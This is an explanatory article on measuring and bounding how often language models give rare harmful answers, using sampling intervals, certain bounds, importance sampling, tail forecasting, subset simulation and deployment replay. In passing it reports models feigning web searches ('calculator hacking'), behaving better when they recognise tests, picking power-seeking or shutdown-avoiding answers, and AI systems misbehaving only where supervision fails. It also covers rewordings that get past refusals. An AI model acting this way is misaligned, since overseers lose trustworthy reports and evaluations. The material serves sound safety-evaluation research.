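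Nobody can compute this sum for a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁶⁴⁰ possible answers of 128 tokens. A computer can quickly calculate the exact probability of any one answer. But the judge has to read each answer to classify it, and no known formula gives the harmful share of a whole branch.

The sum also depends on how the chatbot picks tokens. Raising a setting called temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. At temperature 1, they could prove for 52 of the prompts that the probability of a toxic answer was more than 10%. When the model always picked its most probable token, they could prove this for 31.

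### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The simplest approach is to sample n answers and count the harmful ones. The Clopper–Pearson interval turns this count into limits on the true probability p. For 99% confidence, it splits the permitted 1% error equally between the two ends. The upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of getting the observed count or fewer is 0.5%, and the lower limit is the value at which the probability of getting the observed count or more is 0.5%.

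If none of the answers is harmful, the upper limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.005. For 10,000 answers,

p = 1 − 0.005^(1/10,000) = 0.00053,

or about 5 in 10,000. The rule of three gives 3 in 10,000 because it asks for only 95% confidence and puts all of the permitted error at the upper end. The lower limit is zero, since a model that never gives a harmful answer would have produced the same result.

A single harmful answer among the 10,000 would change the interval to between 0.5 in a million and 7.4 in 10,000. A lower limit above zero requires observing at least one harmful answer, which takes about a million samples on average if the true probability is one in a million.

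### Lower bounds that are certain

A developer who has found some harmful answers can add up their exact probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the probability of harm, because any harmful answers not yet found can only add to it. In the example above, finding all the harmful answers that begin with "Sure" proves that the probability is at least 2 in 10,000; the true probability is 3 in 10,000. The bound has no confidence level because it doesn't rely on a random sample. It is valid whether the developer found the answers by luck, by guessing or with a program that sometimes searches in the wrong places.

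Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed such bounds for three open-weight models. They assumed that an answer stays harmful once it contains harmful text, so they could count every continuation of a harmful beginning as harmful. In most of the experiments, they used a list of forbidden words to judge harm.

The table gives their results at temperature 1, with sampling restricted to the 20 most probable tokens at each step. The intervals are 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals. Each method generated at most about 1,000 tokens per prompt.

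| Model | Subject of the prompt | Interval from sampling | Certain lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | An explosive, for peaceful use | 0–28% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | An explosive, for a bomb | 0–5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 0–9.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Robbing a bank | 0–11.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | An explosive, for a bomb | 0–6.8% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
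| Llama 3.1 8B | Robbing a bank | 0.06–13.1% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 2.7–23.5% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first five rows, sampling found no harmful answers, so it could not rule out a probability of zero, but the certain bound could. The largest certain bound in any experiment was 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, or one answer in about 750,000. The bound for Phi-4 is so small that someone who asked the question once a second might wait a million years for a harmful answer. The true probability may be much higher than the bound.

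The size of the bound matters more than the fact that it is positive. A model that can output any token in its vocabulary gives every possible text, including harmful answers, some probability, however small, so a positive bound is unsurprising.

Sampling did much better in the last two rows, where harmful answers were common. For the Wi-Fi prompt, about 10% of Llama 3.1 8B's sampled answers were harmful, and the lower limit from sampling was about 50 trillion times the certain bound. The sampling intervals are wide because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 11 to 70 answers per prompt. If 10,000 sampled answers included no harmful ones, the upper limit at the same confidence would be 0.037%.

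A bound that holds with certainty can be much tighter when a few answers have most of the probability. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, used the same idea to measure how often models reproduce passages from their training data, either exactly or nearly. For a 50-token passage, more than a trillion texts differ from the original in at most two tokens, but nearly all of them are very improbable. Given the start of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model continued it word for word with a probability of 14.3%, and adding the probabilities of two near copies raised the total to 35.8%.

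For another passage, the certain bound was about 1%, which was 89% of an estimate based on 10,000 samples. Computing the bound took about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. By contrast, Cooper and colleagues calculated that reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% by sampling could take 100,000 samples. Harmful advice is probably harder to bound this way, because a model can phrase the same advice in many ways, each with a small share of the probability.

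### Why safety is harder to prove

The method of Nazeri and colleagues can prove a lower bound on the probability that a model answers a prompt harmfully, for instance that it is at least 1 in 750,000 for some prompt. Its only upper bound comes from sampling, so it cannot prove that the model is safe.

An upper bound that holds with certainty is possible in principle. If the harmless answers found so far have a total probability of 95%, the probability of harm is at most 5%. But an upper bound of one in a million would require finding harmless answers with a total probability of 99.9999%. Every answer that continues a harmful beginning is harmful, so those answers can be counted together. Harmless answers have to be checked to the end, because the sentence after a harmless beginning may be harmful.

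Refusals are a problem too, because there are so many ways to word them. Suppose a model always refuses, but chooses between two equally likely words at 20 places in its refusal. That gives about a million equally likely versions. To prove that at most 10% of answers are harmful, a developer would have to check 90% of them.

Wadhwa and colleagues nevertheless computed guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer, for answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens. They called a prompt safe if they could prove that this probability was at most 10%, and risky if they could prove that it was higher. For Qwen3-4B, they proved 142 of 300 toxicity prompts safe and 54 risky, and could not settle the other 104. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, they proved 279 risky and one safe.

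The table shows the results of examining less probable parts of Qwen3-4B's tree for the toxicity prompts. Each run of the model gives the probabilities for one next token.

| Examined every beginning more probable than | Prompts settled, of 300 | Average gap between the bounds | Runs of the model per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 182 | 27 percentage points | 82 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 197 | 22 percentage points | 561 |
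| 1 in 10,000 | 205 | 18 percentage points | 4,068 |

Fifty times as much computation narrowed the average gap by only a third, and 18% of the probability still belonged to unclassified answers. These bounds can therefore distinguish prompts that often produce toxic text from prompts that usually don't, but they are far from showing that harm is rare. Longer answers would make the gap harder to close, and chatbots often write hundreds of tokens.

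Wadhwa and colleagues also compared their method with their own version of the one-sided method, using 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models. The one-sided method proved fewer prompts risky in all four comparisons, for example 20 instead of 47 for Gemma 3 12B on toxicity. But the threshold was a 10% chance of harm, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better when harmful answers are very rare.

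Computer arithmetic makes all these bounds slightly less certain. The server that ran the models did not return exactly the same probabilities every time. Between two otherwise identical runs, the verdict changed for 3 to 6 of 300 prompts.

### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Developers often judge a model by one answer per question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this misses. They asked five models trained to refuse harmful requests 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a public collection, without adding any wording designed to get around the refusals. For each question, they took one answer made of the most probable tokens, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A language model trained as a judge scored every answer.

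| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one attempt | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A question counts in the right-hand column even if 9,999 of its answers were refusals, so the column doesn't show that most answers were harmful. It does show that a refusal on the first attempt is weak evidence about later attempts. The ranking of models can also change as the number of samples grows. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5 7B did, but after 1,000 samples per question the order had reversed.

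### Importance sampling

The 10,000 answers for each of 313 questions add up to more than 3 million per model. To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from a version of the model in which harmful answers are more common, then reweighted them to correct for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered version, the estimate from k answers is

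(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered version makes each harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, raising the total probability to 1 in 10. Of 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000 of an answer, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the developer sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none would be harmful.

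In the experiments, importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Angell and colleagues also tried it on ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

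The result is an estimate, not a bound, and it can be far too low if the altered version rarely produces the original model's most likely harmful answers. Suppose the original model has only two harmful answers, A and B, and gives A once in a million answers and B once in 10,000. The altered version gives A 10% of the time but B only once in 100,000 answers. In 500 samples from the altered version, the developer will probably see about 50 copies of A and, with 99.5% probability, none of B. The estimate will then be about one in a million, roughly 100 times too low, and the sample will not show the error. If B does appear once, it gets a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to 2%. The method is correct on average only because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

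Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that an accurate estimate takes about e^D samples, where D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence (*The sample size required in importance sampling*, 2015). Here D measures how far the altered version is from a model that gives only the original model's harmful answers, in their original proportions. In the example with A and B, D is about 11.4, so the developer would need about 86,000 samples from the altered version, compared with about 10,000 from the original model. With too few samples, the estimate will very likely be well below the true probability (*Beyond exponential tilting*, 2026).

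Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only against the 10,000 ordinary samples, and they left out questions for which those samples contained no harmful answers. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Even at 1 in 1,000 the check is rough, because ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. For one question, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling.

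### Errors by the judge

All of these numbers depend on the judge, and false alarms matter more as harm gets rarer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Even if a model never gave a harmful answer, this judge would flag at least one of 10,000 answers for 63% of questions, which is about the figure in the table for Qwen2.5 7B. That figure may still be right, since the actual judge may be much more accurate, but false alarms would have to be far rarer than 1 in 10,000 for the right-hand column to measure only the model.

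Analysts can correct a measured rate if they know how often the judge errs. The standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models used as judges, can be written as

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f),

where f is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags and s the share of harmful answers that it catches. Suppose the judge flags 10 of 10,000 answers and catches 90% of harmful ones. If f is 0.05%, the corrected rate is 0.056%, but if f is 0.1%, the corrected rate is zero. By the rule of three, to show that f is below 0.05%, people would have to confirm about 6,000 answers as harmless, and the judge would have to flag none of them.

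*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can also be biased if the answers used to measure the judge's errors differ from those it later scores. Importance sampling could cause this mismatch, because the judge scores answers from the altered version.

The bounds that hold with certainty have the same weakness. If a list of forbidden words defines harm, a refusal that mentions one of the words counts as harmful, while dangerous advice that avoids them all does not. In an earlier experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues used a classifier that counted text as toxic if its score passed a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of prompts they could prove risky for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 243 to 201 out of 318, although the proofs were valid at both thresholds.

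### The same question in other words

Rewording a question can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each of 309 StrongREJECT questions. They asked it only to paraphrase the questions, not to find wording that would get past a refusal. They then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each version, and the estimates often differed from the original question's by several orders of magnitude.

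For a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the increase, so Angell and colleagues also checked with ordinary sampling, taking 100 answers per question for a set of 100 questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original questions and to 61% of the worst paraphrases. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

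A correct bound for one wording can therefore mislead about another. If the estimates for Phi-4 are right, 10,000 sampled answers to the original question about xenophobia would contain no harmful ones 99% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit would then be about 5 in 10,000. That limit would be correct for the original wording, but a user who chose the worst paraphrase would get a harmful answer about one time in five.

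## Rare failures across many prompts

Because the risk varies so much from one prompt to another, a developer needs to know how often the model will receive a prompt it handles badly. Such prompts may be too rare to appear in any test of practical size.

Let p(x) be the probability of a harmful answer to prompt x. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define three quantities for prompts drawn from some distribution:

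- The worst-query risk is the largest p(x) among n prompts.
- The behaviour frequency is the fraction of prompts for which p(x) exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each of n prompts once.

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If p(x) were 1 in 100,000 for every prompt, the aggregate risk over 500,000 prompts would be 99.3%.

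Suppose a developer measures p(x) for 1,000 test prompts, and users then send 100,000 prompts from the same distribution. If the prompts are exchangeable, each of the 101,000 is equally likely to be the riskiest, so there is a 99% chance that the developer never tested the riskiest one. This result requires no further assumptions, but the developer can't use it to work out how much riskier that prompt will be than the tested ones.

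### Extrapolating from the largest values

Hydrologists have the same problem when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. They use extreme value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with sample size. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of n independent draws. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull.

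Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family and a tail that is close to exponential, so that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest score by about the same amount. The score they use is −ln(−ln p(x)), which rises with p(x). They forecast the worst-query risk in four steps:

1. Measure p(x) for the test prompts and convert each value to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
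3. Fit a straight line to these ten points.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n, and convert the score there back to a probability.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a p(x) of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p(x) of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, and a straight line in the scores means it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten. The forecast is therefore 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for 100,000. Small errors grow as the forecast extends to more prompts. If the riskiest prompt in 1,000 had a p(x) of 10^(−4.5), about three times lower, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.3%, almost six times lower.

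The method also assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the tested range. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the model obey any request. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 98% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the line would be fitted only to ordinary prompts. The phrase would have an 86% chance of appearing among 100,000 user prompts, and if it did, the worst-query risk would be close to 100% instead of 1.7%.

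Even without such a jump, the line may bend. A bell curve belongs to the Gumbel family, but its largest values rise by less with each tenfold increase in rarity. Its 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 values are 2.33 and 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. A straight line through them gives 4.62 for the 1-in-100,000 value, but the true value is 4.26.

### How the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested their method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most of these experiments, p(x) was the probability that a model would answer with one particular sentence containing a key fact. This probability is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of conveying the same fact.

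They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table shows each method's average logarithmic error, converted to a factor. A factor of 10 means the forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the ten highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
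|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 19 | 330 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 11 | 13,000 |

For the last row, Jones and colleagues again used a model to help them write 100,000 system prompts, which are the instructions a company uses to set a chatbot's role. They measured how often each prompt led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions on topics such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

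The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within that range 86% of the time. But since the typical error over all the forecasts was a factor of 47, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. Underestimating the risk can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

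In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. They used only substances for which no prompt in a sample of 100 had a p(x) of 50% or more. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by 17 percentage points on average and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

These forecasts are estimates without error bars. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would require running them. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same distribution, although they point out that real attackers adapt their prompts to the model.

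### A forecast without an assumed tail

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk from unseen prompts without assuming any shape for the tail. If p(x) is at or below some threshold for a fraction F of the test prompts, they estimate the probability that at least one of n new prompts will have a p(x) above it as 1 − Fⁿ. For F = 99% and n = 100, this is 63%.

They tried this on 7,725 paraphrases of the StrongREJECT questions, using a random 30% to forecast the worst case among the rest. The forecasts were close at several thresholds. However, each question had 25 paraphrases, and the chance that all 25 landed in the second group is about 1 in 7,500. Nearly every question in the second group therefore also appeared in the first, worded differently, so the experiment gives little evidence about new questions. The values of p(x) in both groups were importance-sampling estimates, so the comparison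 would not have revealed an error common to both.

Without an assumed tail, the method cannot forecast anything worse than the worst test prompt. For a threshold above that prompt's p(x), F is 1 and the forecast is zero, no matter how many new prompts arrive. The rule of three still gives an upper bound: if none of about 2,300 independent test prompts exceeds the threshold, then with 95% confidence at most 0.13% of prompts do, or about 130 in 100,000.

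### Subset simulation

Structural engineers may want to know how often a storm will make a tower fail, when failures are too rare to appear in a few hundred simulated storms. In 2001 Au and Beck introduced subset simulation, which expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. For a tower that fails if its top sways by a metre, the calculation could go like this:

1. Simulate 200 random storms and rank them by how far the tower sways. Suppose the top 20 exceed 40 cm, so the probability of exceeding 40 cm is about 0.1.
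2. Generate 180 more storms by making small random changes to those 20. Reject any change that brings the sway below 40 cm, and use a standard acceptance rule that keeps each kind of storm as common, relative to the others, as it is in nature. Suppose the top 20 of these 200 storms exceed 60 cm.
3. Do the same again, starting from those 20. Suppose the new top 20 exceed 80 cm.
4. Do it once more. Suppose 80 of the 200 storms now exceed a metre, a fraction of 0.4.

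The probability of failure is then about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000. The engineers ran 740 simulations, 200 in the first round and 180 in each of the other three. If they had drawn 740 storms directly from the natural distribution, they would have expected 0.3 failures and had a 74% chance of seeing none.

If the storms within each round were independent, the standard error would be about 38% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 17,500 simulations to achieve the same standard error. In practice the error is larger, because storms made by small changes resemble one another.

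The method can miss failures that are not extreme versions of moderately bad cases. Suppose the tower also fails when a gentle wind gusts in time with its natural sway. If the top 20 storms in the first round are all violent, later rounds will explore only violent storms. The estimate will then omit the failures in gentle wind, and the results will not show the omission.

A lower bound is sometimes possible. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that an idealised form of adaptive multilevel splitting, a closely related method, gives estimates that average out to the true probability. By Markov's inequality, such an estimate is 20 or more times the true probability at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 4 in 10,000 would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is above 2 in 100,000. There is no matching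 upper bound, because a method that usually misses some failures can still be right on average if it occasionally gives a large overestimate.

### RareTrap

To use subset simulation on a chatbot, a developer needs a probability distribution over prompts, a way to change a prompt slightly, and a score that rises gradually towards failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) provide all three in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, with a system called RareTrap. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" language model represents tokens, and the token nearest each point goes into the prompt. A small change to the numbers therefore changes only some of the tokens, or replaces them with nearby ones.

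The failures in Eshra and colleagues' experiments are wasteful rather than harmful. In one set of experiments, the score is the length of the answer, and an answer fails if it reaches a limit such as 20,000 tokens. In the other set, the score measures repetition. RareTrap uses only the model's answers, so they could also test commercial models whose weights are secret.

The table shows, for six of the twelve models, the estimated probability that an answer is at least 20,000 tokens long. All six used the same surrogate, Qwen3-0.6B, so their prompts came from the same distribution.

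| Model | Estimated probability | Prompts used | Length reached by the top tenth, hundredth and thousandth of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 1,900 | 1,425 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 1.3% | 1,900 | 3,706 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 | 330; 562 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 | 2,035; 3,652 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.034% | 3,700 | 878; 1,719; 8,118 |

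The last row follows the same pattern as the tower. After three rounds, Eshra and colleagues had a set of prompts whose answers were at least 8,118 tokens long, which happens for about one prompt in 1,000. About a third of these answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated overall rate of such answers is 0.034%. They would have expected about one among 3,700 prompts drawn directly.

The researchers compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, with five runs for each. In every case, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons. They also warn that ties, such as two answers of the same length, can bias the estimates.

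The figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude are also weaker because the theory assumes that a prompt always gets the same answer. The open-weight models met this assumption because they always picked their most probable token. GPT-5.4 and Claude sampled their answers at random, so a prompt could survive a round because of one unusually long answer.

The estimates also depend heavily on the surrogate. Nemotron Nano 9B exceeded the limit on 54.5% of prompts built from its own token representations, but on 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Both figures may be correct because they describe different distributions of prompts. Neither distribution represents what people type, and Eshra and colleagues caution that their figures are "controlled reference measures" rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

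Harmful content would be harder to study this way than length. Every answer has a length, so there is always a top tenth to start from. If a judge scores every refusal as zero and nearly all the answers are refusals, most scores are tied and the first round can't pick out a top tenth.

### Estimates from inside the model

A model's internal numbers can show how close it came to a different output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, uses this idea to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property, given an exactly specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on AI alignment and control, lists this estimation problem among those it wants researchers to work on. It is concerned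 that an AI system trying to subvert human supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision would fail.

Measuring a model's internal signals could help developers estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in testing. Suppose a model fails only when two internal signals are both high, and each is high for one prompt in 1,000. In 10,000 tests, each signal will be high about ten times. If the signals are independent, both are high for one prompt in a million, and there is a 99% chance that the tests include no such prompt. The developer can still estimate that one-in-a-million rate by multiplying the two measured frequencies.

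If the signals are not independent, the true rate could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000. Only the upper end is a bound that needs no assumption about how the signals are related.

Wu and Hilton studied a narrow version of the problem, where the rare event is a small model giving a particular token the highest score. Some of their methods search for prompts that produce the token, then use importance sampling to correct for the search. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds nothing, so the estimate is zero.

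Another of their methods, quadratic logit decomposition, works much like the example with two signals. It records the numbers in the model's last layer for n prompts and rescales them to make them uncorrelated. It then splits each prompt's numbers into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives n² combinations, so 1,000 prompts yield a million. The estimate is the fraction of combinations in which the target token would have the highest logit.

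This works if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated numbers need not be independent. Suppose a signal s is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and a second signal is always s². The two are uncorrelated, but s is never 0 when s² is 1. Mixing values from different prompts would give that combination 22% of the time. Parulekar and Liu report that in real models, the errors from assuming independence mostly make rare events look too common.

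One proposed method doesn't require independence. It fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers, then moves step by step towards the target token, as in subset simulation, using the model's own scores to measure progress. The fitted distribution limits the estimate's accuracy, because it may allow combinations of numbers that no real prompt produces.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

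Which of these methods is best depends partly on how one scores the errors. The ordinary difference is useless for tiny probabilities, because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event is off by only 0.000001. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability q and an estimate p is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true value, and it penalises underestimates more than overestimates. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

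Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer would not know the true probabilities for a real model and so could not make this adjustment. Parulekar and Liu's loss stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

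They tested models with one, two and four layers on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method outperformed quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who fears missing a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer it, but its estimates are not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

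### Replaying real conversations

In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model writes the next answer in real conversations that users had with its predecessor. Its distribution of prompts is far more realistic than that of any of these methods, but it cannot estimate such small probabilities. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur, fixing the forecasts before looking at the results. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases.

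The simulation was most useful for detecting change. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI also tests with a set of hard prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts.

Williams and colleagues also predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming each rate stayed the same as the previous model's. The results for GPT-5.4 did not support this. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, partly because many rates had barely changed. Rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation did better in eight of those.

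The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. If two cases had turned up in 100,000 simulated answers, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit would have been about 7 per 100,000. That limit would apply only to the rate in simulation, so the deployed model's rate could exceed it.

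To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own conversations. The prompts then came from the right distribution, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools responded. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that users' prompts changed relatively little between these releases.

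Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all traditional tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, traditional tests will underestimate its failure rate, however many prompts they contain.

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

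OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing among a million simulated ones. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to fail, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

Developers could also apply Jones and colleagues' extrapolation to p(x) for real prompts. At 500 answers per prompt, 100,000 prompts would require 50 million sampled answers. The number could be much lower in practice, because the forecast uses only the ten highest values and developers could stop sampling early for prompts that look safe. But if a new model comes with a new tool, the old conversations may contain no prompt that would reveal a failure that occurs only when people use that tool.

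## Bounding harm with a model of the world

A bound on the harm from a chatbot also requires a model of what happens in the world after it responds, because even a perfect replay of users' conversations would show only what the chatbot writes.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making a model of the world an explicit part of the safety argument. A "guaranteed safe" system comes with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds how reliably it does, assuming the world behaves like the model.

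Suppose a company wants to fly delivery drones over a town. Its world model includes the drone's mass and thrust, and an assumed maximum gust speed of 15 metres per second. The specification is that the drone stays within two metres of its route. A quantitative guarantee could then be that, under this model, a drone violates this specification on at most one flight in a million.

That guarantee applies only within the model. If real gusts exceed 15 metres per second on one flight in 10,000, the drone might leave the corridor on every such flight. The upper limit on the overall chance of leaving the corridor is then 1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000, or about one flight in 9,900. Nearly all of that comes from error in the wind model, so a tighter proof would barely lower it.

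Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for longer tasks. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in 1,000, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000. The developer also has to find ε, and tests can bound it only for conditions like those tested.

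### How good the components have to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank each component by how much safety it would provide. The ranking for world models runs from no model, through simulators learned from data and causal models that experts have audited, to models proven consistent with the laws of physics. The ranking for verifiers runs from no testing to proofs short enough for people to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels give strong guarantees, and even the lowest of those three requires a formula for how much of the system's range the tests have covered.

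They think this effort is necessary because tests miss too much. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, though better materials and inspections presumably helped too.

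People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving the system safe in every case. This avoids predicting anyone's behaviour, but it can make the system useless. If any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car could never be proved safe to drive past a pavement at normal speed.

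The specification can be just as difficult. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its network. Simple proxies for harm may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for them.

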